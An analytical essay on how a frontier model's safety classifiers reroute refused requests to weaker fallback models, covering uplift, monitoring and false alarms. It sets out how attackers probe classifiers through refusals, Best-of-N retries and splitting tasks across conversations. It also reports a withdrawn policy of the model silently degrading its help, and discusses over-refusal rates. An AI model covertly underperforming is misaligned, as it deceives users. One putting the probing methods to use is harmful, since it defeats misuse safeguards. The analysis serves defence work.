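This could make the fallback answer more useful to someone misusing the models, because Opus 4.8 may be able to follow a plan that it couldn't have made. This is an inference, as Anthropic's documentation of what passes between the models contains no measurements of how well the second model uses it.

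The inherited conversation can also help the safeguards. Anthropic says the classifiers on Opus 5, which receives Fable 5's biology requests, check everything the model reads, not just the latest message. They can therefore take into account earlier messages that show what the user wants. If the same person opened a new conversation and asked only for the last step, the classifiers would have much less evidence of that person's intent.

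*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when several AI agents share a job, only the agent that receives the refusal moves to the fallback model, and the others stay on Fable 5. A Fable 5 agent can then fit the weaker model's work into the rest of the job. Fable 5's classifiers also check what that agent reads, so they may block the work at that point. If they don't, the finished work comes from both models, and neither model's own score measures it.

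### An answer stopped halfway

A classifier can also cut Fable 5 off partway through an answer. What happens to the unfinished text depends on whether the developer's program streams answers (shows them as the model writes them).

With streaming, the user has already seen the partial answer. If the developer has turned on server-side fallback, Anthropic passes that text to the fallback model, which continues from where Fable 5 stopped. Anthropic doesn't pass on reasoning or tool calls from the interrupted answer, so the fallback model has to decide whether to take an action that Fable 5 had begun. Without streaming, the fallback model answers without the partial text, and the user never sees it, although the customer still pays for it.

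Developers usually choose streaming so that people can start reading before the answer is finished, but the choice also affects how much of the stronger model's work remains after a refusal. If Fable 5 has set out the right approach before the classifier reacts, Opus 4.8 may only need to fill in the details. It may also be less likely to refuse when it starts in the middle of an answer. Both effects are inferences, and the first is limited because a classifier that checks the output as it appears will, if it works well, stop it before the most dangerous part.

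Opus 4.8 normally rejects requests that supply the opening of its reply, so ordinary users can't ask it to continue another model's answer. Bricken and colleagues describe an exception for retries after a refusal partway through an answer, which lets a developer attach Fable 5's partial text and have Opus 4.8 continue from it. AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, allows these retries only if the added text is the first model's own partial output and the rest of the request exactly matches the refused one.

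Anthropic also tells developers to treat partial output from a refusal as incomplete and discard it. This seems to conflict with a feature that builds on the same text. Perhaps the advice is for programs that stop at the refusal, where a partial answer could be mistaken for a complete one.

### Hidden reasoning

Claude models can reason at length before they answer, and users see at most a summary of that reasoning. On a difficult job, the reasoning may contain much of what makes Fable 5 better, such as the approaches it tried and why it gave them up.

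Very little of the first model's reasoning reaches the fallback model. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no Opus model can read reasoning produced by Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2. Anthropic's servers drop that reasoning when a conversation falls back from one of these models to an Opus model. They also drop the first model's reasoning when Opus 5.5 falls back to an older Opus model, or Sonnet 5.5 to Sonnet 5.

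Reasoning passes more freely from weaker models to stronger ones. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 can read the reasoning of many weaker models, so a user who switches back after a fallback may keep what the weaker model worked out. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, fast model, is an unusual case. If a developer retries one of its refused requests on Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, the second model can read Haiku's reasoning on some platforms, including Anthropic's own API. Because the second model is more capable, any protection has to come from its own safeguards.

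Anthropic built these restrictions to make distillation harder and to stop people from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, possibly adversarial, set. As a side effect, they probably preserve some of the capability gap, because Opus 4.8 sees Fable 5's conclusions but not the reasoning behind them. It is hard to say how much this protects, because a clear written plan may carry most of the value of that reasoning, while a terse one may leave the weaker model guessing.

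Automatic fallback appears to be exempt from Anthropic's limits on moving whole sessions to less capable models, at least for the visible part of the conversation.

### Staying on the fallback model

After a server-side fallback on the API, Anthropic keeps a record for about an hour of which model took over. Later requests in the same conversation go straight to that model if the developer still has fallback turned on. This saves the customer from paying for another predictable refusal.

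A misuser probably loses Fable 5's help with the rest of the conversation, including steps that look harmless. Fable 5's stricter classifiers also stop checking later requests, which leaves the fallback model's own safeguards to check them. That seems acceptable while Fable 5 isn't answering, since its classifiers are strict mainly because of what Fable 5 can do.

The one-hour memory is a weak safeguard by itself, and Anthropic doesn't present it as one. It covers only one conversation, and Anthropic's servers may try the original model again at any time. App users can switch back whenever they like, although the original request may set off the classifiers again. This repeated check probably does more than the routing to keep Fable 5 from doing the remaining work.

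### A long job with one blocked step

Suppose an online shop occasionally charges customers twice, and a programmer asks Fable 5 to find out why. Over thirty messages, Fable 5 traces the fault to two parts of the program that sometimes process the same order at the same moment, and it rewrites the payment code to prevent this. The last step is to test the fix by sending many simultaneous orders to the shop's own test server. A classifier wrongly flags the test as an attack tool, and Opus 4.8 takes over.

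Writing the test is routine, so switching models is only a minor inconvenience for the programmer. The table gives an invented chance of success for each step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Fable 5 alone | Opus 4.8 alone | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Repair the code | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Write the final test | 95% | 90% | 90% |
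| Whole job | 68% | 22% | 65% |

The switch lowers the programmer's chance of success by only a few percentage points, because the step on which the two models differ was already finished. Based on the models' own scores, the chance should have fallen by about two-thirds. If the classifier had stopped the first message instead, the programmer's chance would have been 22%, Opus 4.8's own score.

The same arithmetic would apply to a harmful job, so the protection depends on whether the classifier reacts before or after the hardest part. For exploits, the published scores are fairly reassuring. Opus 4.8, the weaker model, does worst near the end, so a classifier that reacts before then leaves it the hardest step. But on ExploitBench the average block came after 27 turns, when the first model may already have done that step. In a long biology project, the hardest part may be the early planning.

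The closest published evidence on combined performance is the Terminal-Bench result. It doesn't suggest that Opus 4.8 gains much from inheriting Fable 5's work, since the trials that fell back to Opus 4.8 seem to have gone rather badly. But it doesn't show how Opus 4.8 would have done on those tasks by itself. Anthropic could find out by running Opus 4.8 on them twice, once from the beginning and once from the point where Fable 5 stopped.

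### Copying by hand

A defender of rerouting can reply that none of this is new, because anyone can copy Fable 5's plan into a conversation with Opus 4.8 and ask for the next step. They can also paste it into an open-weight model, and Anthropic can't prevent that. On this view, automatic transfer only saves the user some effort, much as automatic switching saves them from opening a menu.

For someone determined to misuse a model, this is mostly right. Copying the request by hand even gives them an advantage, because they can leave out anything incriminating. Automatic transfer includes the whole conversation, which makes the purpose easier for the fallback model's safeguards to detect.

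The reply works less well for people who wouldn't bother to copy their earlier work to another model. Copying one plan is easy, but a long agent session can contain hundreds of messages, tool results and file changes, and someone who has just been refused may not rebuild all of it elsewhere. They might still try Opus 4.8, but without the earlier session's context.

The added-risk formula assumes that the fallback model's answer provides the same uplift however the person reaches it. If inheritance matters, there are two values: *u*₁ for a person who starts afresh and a larger *u*₂ for one whose conversation moves automatically. The formula becomes:

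**added risk = *p* × *u*₂ − *a* × *p* × *u*₁**

The weak, well-guarded fallback in the earlier table had an added risk of 0.3. Suppose the inherited work doubles its uplift from 10 to 20. If everyone who switches by hand also copies the earlier work, they get the full 20 either way, and the added risk is 0.6. If they all start afresh, it is 3.3, eleven times the original figure. That is still small on a scale where the primary model's full answer scores 100, but the reply depends on how much people really copy.

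The reply also complicates the capability-gap argument. If copying is easy, a misuser can benefit from both models even when the provider uses a hard block. Opus 4.8's solo score then understates the danger with or without rerouting, and ending the rerouting would do little to reduce that danger.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people could do more harm with a combination of models than with any one of them, even if each was safe when tested alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that a strong model with safeguards could greatly improve a weak, unguarded model's results on difficult biosecurity questions. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reported that apparently harmless answers from a well-guarded model can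 make an open-weight model more dangerous.

Those findings mostly concern a second model with few or no safeguards. They apply most directly to a gateway that sends refused requests to an open-weight model, and less directly to Opus 4.8, which still blocks many requests. But they are evidence against judging a fallback arrangement by testing each model separately.

### Defences that follow the whole exchange

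Discarding partial output is the simplest defence, and Anthropic's servers already do it for answers that aren't streamed. Doing the same for streamed answers would make the fallback model start again, but the user would still have the partial text on the screen. A misuser could paste it back in, and a legitimate user would see the answer break off and restart. The benefit seems modest unless the provider also delays the stream until the classifier has checked each part.

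A classifier can also judge each piece of an answer together with the request and everything written so far. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an exchange classifier that does this after first checking the prompt alone. The earlier design used one classifier for the prompt and another that saw only the output, so it could miss text that looks innocent without its question. The paper reports that its standard input classifiers could already judge exchanges without special training. After a fallback, an exchange classifier could judge the second model's continuation together with the text it inherited, if the system passes both along.

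Longer jobs need monitoring across many messages. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on conversations in which a user had divided a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that saw one message at a time caught 78% of the harmful ones, and one that read the whole conversation caught 96%. They scored 0.90 and 0.96 respectively at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

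The monitors' timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each conversation from the AI agent's first harmful step to its completion of the goal. The whole-conversation monitor raised its first alarm within that stretch only 17% of the time, and the best monitor did so about 50% of the time. Almost all the mistimed alarms came too early. For rerouting, an early alarm is safer than a late one because the weaker model takes over before the stronger one has contributed much, but it also moves harmless users to the weaker model when their first steps look similar to those of a harmful task.

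The monitors also flagged conversations in which no harm occurred. Even the versions designed to judge the agent's actions usually flagged between 28% and 48% of matched conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A monitor on a fallback model could make the same mistake and block a harmless continuation, because the conversation it inherits already contains a stopped request.

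These results are better evidence of the value of context than of how a real service would perform. A language model wrote nearly all of the test conversations, and Pramod and colleagues warn that good scores don't show how well a monitor would work against a deliberate adversary. A 10% limit on false alarms is also generous. By comparison, Anthropic's early figure for Fable 5 was a fallback in fewer than 5% of all sessions.

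Someone can also spread a task over separate conversations, and a monitor that reads only one of them will miss it. Brown and colleagues tested a defence that keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's history and uses a classifier to judge them together. This improved detection from 0.71 to 0.86 on the same scale with a larger classifier, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one trained on examples of the attacks. An attacker who anticipated the defence could still cause many more false alarms.

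This kind of monitoring works only if the provider can tell that the requests come from the same person. Anthropic is fairly well placed to do this when Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, because both models run under the same account, so Anthropic could judge the two halves of a job together.

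## What rerouting reveals to attackers and to providers

When Anthropic moves a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the user learns that a classifier fired, and an attacker can use that notice to look for wording that gets through. Anthropic also learns that the account sent something risky enough to set off a classifier, and it can use its records to find the attacker if it keeps them long enough.

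### How refusals help someone probe a classifier

Probing a classifier means sending it many versions of a request and noting which ones it stops. After enough attempts, an attacker has a rough idea of what the classifier reacts to and may find a harmful version it misses.

Attackers can probe the classifiers without rerouting, because a hard block also shows whether a request was refused. On Anthropic's API, the refusal also includes its category, whether or not the developer has set up a fallback. A rerouted reply includes the same category and the names of the two models. If Anthropic replaced every reroute with a hard block, attackers would lose almost no information about the classifiers.

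The category label reveals more than a bare refusal. The extra information is often useless to an attacker, since somebody who asks for malware knows why the request failed. It is more useful when a request touches two restricted areas, such as a machine-learning project that uses data about viruses, because the label shows which classifier blocked it. The label also confirms that a classifier stopped the request, rather than the model's own training. But an honest developer needs the same information to fix a false positive, and Anthropic's servers use the category to choose the fallback model.

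Rerouting even makes it slightly harder to probe Fable 5's classifiers. After a fallback on the API, later requests in the same conversation normally skip Fable 5, so attackers learn nothing more about the classifiers from them.

Easy repetition is a bigger problem than the label. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation had a 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 10 would succeed about 10% of the time, and at least one of 300 about 95% of the time. The real odds are probably lower, because a classifier that stops one wording tends to stop similar ones, but a safeguard that stops nearly all single attempts can still fail against a few hundred.

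A provider can't treat every reworded request as an attack. Anthropic tells people who switch back to Fable 5 after a fallback that editing their previous message often helps. For the first few attempts, a student who follows this advice looks much like someone probing the classifier.

### The hidden limits on Fable 5

A provider can make probing harder by giving users no feedback. Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with hidden safeguards that worked this way, but only for requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many machines, and AI chip design. A user who asked for help with one of these tasks would stay on Fable 5 and get deliberately weaker help without being told.

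Anthropic itself disclosed the policy, in one paragraph of a 319-page technical report. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it and quoted the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Willison thought this was the first time the company had announced a silent intervention of this kind. He disliked the idea of a model corrupting its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

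The protest began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions from AI researchers, developers and policy experts, including some who usually side with Anthropic. Much of the anger was about trust, because critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to make clear that it wouldn't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. This charge is serious for Anthropic because the company often has to ask the public to accept its own account of its safeguards.

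Other critics objected to the restriction itself as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. He thought the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that researchers studying cancer or Alzheimer's would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Making the safeguard visible doesn't address either objection, although a cancer researcher who saw a refusal would at least know to look for help elsewhere.

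Hidden limits can also make research less reliable. WinBuzzer (2026) argued that hidden degradation can look like ordinary model behaviour in an evaluation, whereas visible routing lets evaluators distinguish what a model can do from what its provider allows. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on training infrastructure might have recorded a poor score without knowing whether the model lacked the skill or a safeguard had suppressed it. An engineer might have spent days looking for a mistake caused by the model's weakened advice.

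Customers also had reason to complain about the price. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 (a token is a piece of text usually shorter than a word). The weakened answers still came from Fable 5, so customers presumably paid the full rate for them. When a request falls back to another model, Anthropic charges that model's rates for the answer.

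In a statement reproduced in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. This is a real advantage, because attackers who don't know which attempts failed can't easily adjust their wording. The classifier therefore needs less of a safety margin around the requests it is meant to stop.

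But the secrecy was probably least effective against the people Anthropic was most worried about. Once the technical report disclosed the policy, any rival AI developer knew not to trust Fable 5 on these tasks and could check its work against another model's or run its own tests. Such checks take more effort than reading a notice, but they are easier for a large AI company than for a university group. Anthropic also acknowledged in the revised report that it was unsure how severe the risk from faster AI development was, which makes it harder to justify misleading customers.

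Anthropic apologised and announced the reversal by 10 June, the day after the launch, and revised the technical report on 11 June. It also promised that API refusals would include a reason. Few people can have seen the new arrangement at first, because Fable 5 was suspended from 12 June.

Anthropic warned in its statement to Fortune that the change might mean more false positives for users as it refined the classifiers. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for knowing which model answered, particularly as a hidden false positive is worse than a visible one. The person it affects can't report it, reword the request or go elsewhere.

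Third-party software can still hide the switch. In a Cursor forum thread, *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user of the coding editor suspected that Opus was answering some requests. The reply confirmed that the editor had no indicator for this and still showed such requests as Fable 5, although the usage records would show the change. A developer comparing models in Cursor could therefore credit Fable 5 with work by Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic had labelled the response correctly.

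### Making repeated attempts cost more

With the safeguards visible, Anthropic has tried to make probing them more expensive. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic didn't charge for refusals that came before any output, so someone could send many blocked requests for free.

Anthropic now charges for such refusals in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, which it says is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. It chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them, as of September 2026. Its developer guide refers to low volumes of false positives and its help pages refer to low rates, but Anthropic publishes neither figure. A category could have a low volume because few people ask about it, in which case a biologist might still pay for a mistaken refusal fairly often.

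The charge for a short prompt is small. The table shows what blocked requests would cost at Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, before any discount for cached text.

| Length of each prompt | 300 blocked attempts | 100,000 blocked attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | $1.50 | $500 |
| 100,000 tokens | $300 | $100,000 |

The charge does little to stop a patient person trying a few hundred versions of a short question, who would hardly notice it. It matters more to someone who probes in the middle of long agent sessions or runs a very large operation, such as collecting answers to train a rival model. This fits Anthropic's stated aim of disrupting attacks at scale.

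Cybersecurity refusals remain free if they come before any output. Probing is therefore cheapest in the area where the measured gap between Fable 5 and its fallback model is widest, so a successful bypass could be worth the most. Anthropic presumably doesn't charge for these refusals because its classifiers stop a lot of legitimate security work, and charging would make defenders pay for the classifiers' mistakes. That is a fair reason, but classifiers with fewer false positives would stop less legitimate work and also let Anthropic charge for cybersecurity refusals.

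Until then, providers have to rely more on rate limits. Every refused request counts against the account's limit, even if it is free, and a fallback attempt also counts against the fallback model's limit. This slows down a single account but does less against an attacker with many accounts, as the distillation campaigns showed.

Anthropic also says that it is refining the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by using "a range of account trust signals", which it doesn't name, to block fewer legitimate requests. These signals could also make probing less useful, because the limits an attacker finds with a new account might differ from those that apply to an established customer. If refusals lower an account's standing, probing might even change the limits for that account.

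The drawback is that a trusted account becomes more valuable to steal. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved business customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials. An attacker who takes over a trusted account may inherit its good reputation, at least until the provider notices the change in behaviour.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks also considers the number of attempts. A technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores lower for "ease of weaponization" than one that works on the first or second try. That makes sense if retries cost money or bring the account to Anthropic's attention. But if software can retry cheaply and unnoticed, a technique that needs 300 attempts may be nearly as dangerous as one that needs two.

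### What the provider keeps

A refusal gives Anthropic a record of the account, the request and the category, whether or not another model answers. Rerouting also lets Anthropic see what the user does next. If the user accepts an ordinary answer from Opus 4.8 and moves on, the refusal may have been a false positive. Anthropic can also see whether the user keeps pressing for the same exploit. A hard block is more likely to send the user to another company, where Anthropic can't see what they do.

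The one-hour record that keeps a conversation on its fallback model identifies the conversation by a hash, a short code calculated from the earlier messages. The record doesn't contain the text of those messages, so it couldn't show anyone what the user was trying to do.

A provider needs the prompts and answers to look for misuse. Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep them after processing a request. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default required 30 days' retention for what it calls covered models, on every platform that offers them. It hopes to use the retained data to detect attacks such as Best-of-N jailbreaking and long campaigns of espionage or data extortion. The rule didn't affect people on Claude's consumer plans, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

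Anthropic says its staff can't read the retained conversations by default. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Anthropic doesn't directly address whether the rule covers an answer from a fallback model. As of November 2026, its *Covered Models* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the matching Mythos models, but no Opus model. Read literally, the rule covers the request that a classifier stopped on Fable 5 but not the answer that Opus 4.8 then wrote. However, Anthropic doesn't normally allow zero retention in any workspace (a division of a customer's account with its own settings) that can use a covered model. If both models run in the same workspace, Anthropic will therefore probably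 keep the fallback answer too, under the workspace's ordinary terms.

This leaves some gaps. Customers can keep zero retention in their other workspaces, so if a company's own software sends the retry from one of those, Anthropic might keep the refused request but not the answer. And when Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, neither model is covered. Opus 5 could refuse an exploit request from a customer with zero retention, and Opus 4.8 could answer it, without Anthropic keeping the text of either exchange. The classifiers would still check both attempts as they happened.

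Anthropic has also loosened the rule for Fable itself. Eligible businesses can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero retention for internal applications while they wait for a new system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under that system, a customer can store the data in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated monitoring checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

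The monitoring sends its warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. A bank, for example, is well placed to recognise a stolen password or an employee behaving oddly. This works less well if the customer itself is misusing the model, or if it has set up its own software to retry refused requests and sees nothing wrong with the result. Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply to customers with temporary zero retention, but it doesn't explain how much they can detect without stored data.

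### OpenAI's restrictions on accounts

OpenAI has chosen a different compromise between privacy and monitoring. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's existing systems for zero-retention customers judged each interaction by itself, so they could miss someone who repeatedly probed the safeguards or split the work among several accounts. With the new system, the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the type and severity of a warning and can act on it, but its staff can't read the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that early customers were testing the system.

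When suspicious cybersecurity activity on its API passes a threshold, OpenAI can also cut off a user's or an entire organisation's access to a model. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for these restrictions, and customers who think it has made a mistake can ask support to restore access sooner. It warns that it is still calibrating the system, which may flag legitimate security research.

A threshold gives an attacker less information than a separate refusal for each request. The attacker learns that the account has crossed the threshold but not necessarily which request was responsible, and then has to wait or find another account. A threshold also harms honest users more, since a researcher can lose a week's access instead of one answer. For organisations with zero retention, OpenAI applies the threshold and also blocks individual requests, so they get more detailed feedback about the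 classifier than customers whose data OpenAI keeps.

### Whether repeated reroutes identify misusers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, in explaining these systems, gives figures showing that repeated reroutes help identify misuse. Anthropic says it has seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" in recent months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. It doesn't say how many of the accounts involved had repeatedly set off the classifiers, or how many harmless accounts had too. The companies' reports on particular attacks may contain relevant cases, but a few cases wouldn't show how often the signal is wrong.

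If a provider flags accounts for frequent rerouting, most of them could belong to harmless customers, because misusers are rare. Suppose that 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to misusers, and that in a given week 80% of the misusers and 2% of everyone else have at least ten requests rerouted. If the provider flagged every account that reached ten, it would flag 80 misusers and 1,998 harmless customers, so only about 4% of the flagged accounts would belong to misusers. Many of the harmless customers would probably be security researchers and biologists, whose ordinary work sets off the classifiers far more often than most people's does.

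Counting reroutes would still help providers choose which accounts to examine more closely, because it would cut the search from 100,000 accounts to about 2,000, but a high count would be a poor reason to ban anyone. If better classifiers halved the share of harmless accounts that reached ten reroutes, misusers' share of the flagged accounts would rise to about 7%.

The content of the requests should help a provider more than their number. Brown and colleagues found some support for this when they had a classifier judge a user's most suspicious requests together, although the improvement was small for one of the two classifiers they tried. A provider could test the idea on real traffic by checking whether accounts it banned for other reasons had an unusual pattern of reroutes before the ban. Anthropic has the records to do this for many of its customers, at least until it deletes those records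 after 30 days.

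## False alarms and the alternatives to rerouting

Misusers are rare, so if a classifier screens everybody's requests, most of the requests it stops will be harmless, even if it is accurate. A provider that blocks every false positive outright has a strong reason to loosen its classifier. If a second model gives those users a decent answer, the provider can keep the classifier strict and let fewer harmful requests reach the primary model. This is probably the best practical argument for rerouting. It goes further than the direct-access argument, which is only that rerouting does little harm.

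### The safety margin

A classifier can be thought of as scoring each request by how dangerous it looks, with the provider deciding how high a score to allow. If the provider stopped only plainly harmful requests, an attacker could get a dangerous request through by toning it down. Anthropic therefore also stops a safety margin of probably harmless requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

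The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get an attacker only slightly past the classifier. If the margin is wide, what the attacker reaches was probably harmless anyway. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic thought all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far were of this minor kind, including the one Amazon found. A wide margin probably helps less when someone disguises a dangerous request so well that the classifier labels it as everyday work.

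To illustrate the downside of a wider margin, suppose a provider handles 100,000 sessions, 10 of them malicious, and can choose between two settings.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious sessions stopped | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless sessions stopped | 1% | 5% |
| Harmless sessions stopped | About 1,000 | About 5,000 |
| Malicious sessions missed, on average | 0.5 | 0.1 |

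The stricter setting stops 4,000 more harmless sessions and 0.4 more malicious ones, or 10,000 harmless sessions for each extra malicious one. At either setting, about 99% or more of the stopped sessions are harmless. With hard blocks, few companies would accept that many false alarms unless a single missed session could do enormous damage.

### What a second answer changes

Suppose a harmless user loses one unit of value when they get no answer, and a fifth of a unit when they get a somewhat worse answer from the fallback model. Harmless users then lose 1,000 units in total under the stricter setting with rerouting, the same as under the looser setting with hard blocks, but the provider misses a fifth as many malicious sessions under the stricter setting.

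But the malicious sessions that the classifier stops also go to the fallback model. The next table includes them for the two invented fallback models from the added-risk example. One was weak, well guarded and easy to find, and the other was strong, loosely guarded and obscure. The table assumes that a malicious session the classifier misses gets the primary model's full uplift of 100, and that some misusers try the fallback model themselves after a hard block.

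| Arrangement | Cost to harmless users | Total uplift, weak fallback | Total uplift, strong fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser setting, hard block | 1,000 | 76 | 187 |
| Looser setting, rerouting | 200 | 79 | 734 |
| Stricter setting, hard block | 5,000 | 37 | 153 |
| Stricter setting, rerouting | 1,000 | 40 | 723 |

With the weak fallback, a provider that moves from the looser setting with hard blocks to the stricter one with rerouting cuts the total uplift almost in half without leaving harmless users worse off. With the strong fallback, the same move nearly quadruples the uplift. The argument therefore depends on the choice of fallback model as much as the direct-access argument does.

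The benefit also appears only if the provider tightens its classifier. Rerouting at the looser setting makes users happier and misusers slightly better off. Anthropic's conduct at the launch of Fable 5 suggests that it did set stricter classifiers because it could reroute. According to Anthropic, the alternative to launching with very broad biology safeguards was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined them. In its launch post, Anthropic called an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Anthropic doesn't say that it would have chosen narrower classifiers without a fallback, but a public model that refused nearly every question about biology would have been hard to sell.

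### How often requests fall back

In Anthropic's early data, fallback occurred at least once in under 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collected much higher rates from independent testers. All figures in the table come from Fable 5 around its launch.

| Source of the figure | Fallback or refusal rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 5% | Users' sessions |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | About 8% | Tasks from 10 tests of economically useful work |
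| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | Long tasks for AI agents |
| Vals AI | Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions |
| ProgramBench | 100% | All tasks in the benchmark |

These figures are compatible because they cover different kinds of use. Most people who use Fable 5 never ask about viruses or exploits, and their sessions keep Anthropic's average low. Difficult scientific and technical work makes up a much larger share of benchmarks than of ordinary use. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions, and Agents' Last Exam also found that the classifiers flagged science tasks. A biologist can expect a rate closer to Vals AI's figure at launch than to Anthropic's. Anthropic's per-session figure may also hide how a fallback affects a long job, since it counts a session once whether the switch came at the first message or the last.

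None of the rates is a false-positive rate. Nearly every stop was a mistake in the sense that the testers meant no harm, but some cybersecurity tests ask for exactly the work that Anthropic wants to keep from strangers, and a classifier that allowed it for testers would also allow it for attackers.

Vals AI's results also show how much rerouting can help. It scored Fable 5 once with fallback on and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. So Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of all the GPQA questions after a classifier stopped Fable 5. For someone doing that kind of science, a hard block would have made the product much less useful, while rerouting left it among the best available.

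The second answer is less satisfactory for long jobs. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

### Fewer fallbacks since August

For the August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should stop, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. People who ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms are now much less likely to be switched to another model.

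In August, Anthropic said the 85% reduction applied to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September wording is accurate, professional biologists probably saw a much smaller reduction, because their research questions still go to Opus models.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic also said Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a rule change, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing or for finding flaws in compiled programs still fall back to another model. Interventions can drop because a classifier has become more accurate or because the company has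 decided to allow more, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish the two.

Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin on Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cybersecurity skills. According to its technical report, the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

With Fable 5.2 in November, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% again. If both reductions covered the same mix of work, Fable 5.2 would make about 16% as many of these blocks as Fable 5 did at first. But the September figure covers Claude Code, while the November figure also includes Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. Anthropic reported both as reductions, not as shares of sessions, so they can't be used to update the original 5%.

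Opus 5 also reroutes fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On every request, a small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and output more carefully. The probe takes little compute, and it can raise many false alarms without causing many needless reroutes if the second model clears most of them. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic says only that most requests don't trigger a fallback.

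Rerouting makes up for an imprecise classifier, so it should matter less as precision improves. In the invented example, if a classifier stopped 99% of malicious sessions and only 1% of harmless ones, harmless users would lose 1,000 units with hard blocks, the same as under the stricter setting with rerouting. The total uplift with the weak fallback would be 37 instead of 40.

### Hard blocks

A hard block suits requests that no model should answer, and it is the safer choice when the only available fallback model is strong and lightly guarded. It also makes the refusal clear to the user, and the provider doesn't have to measure what a second model can do.

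When the classifier is wrong, it blocks legitimate users. Someone in a chat can reword the message or start again, but an agent working overnight may stop, and its owner finds the job unfinished in the morning. False alarms do the least harm where rewording is easy, as with requests that trigger the classifier for reasoning extraction.

### A partial answer from the same model

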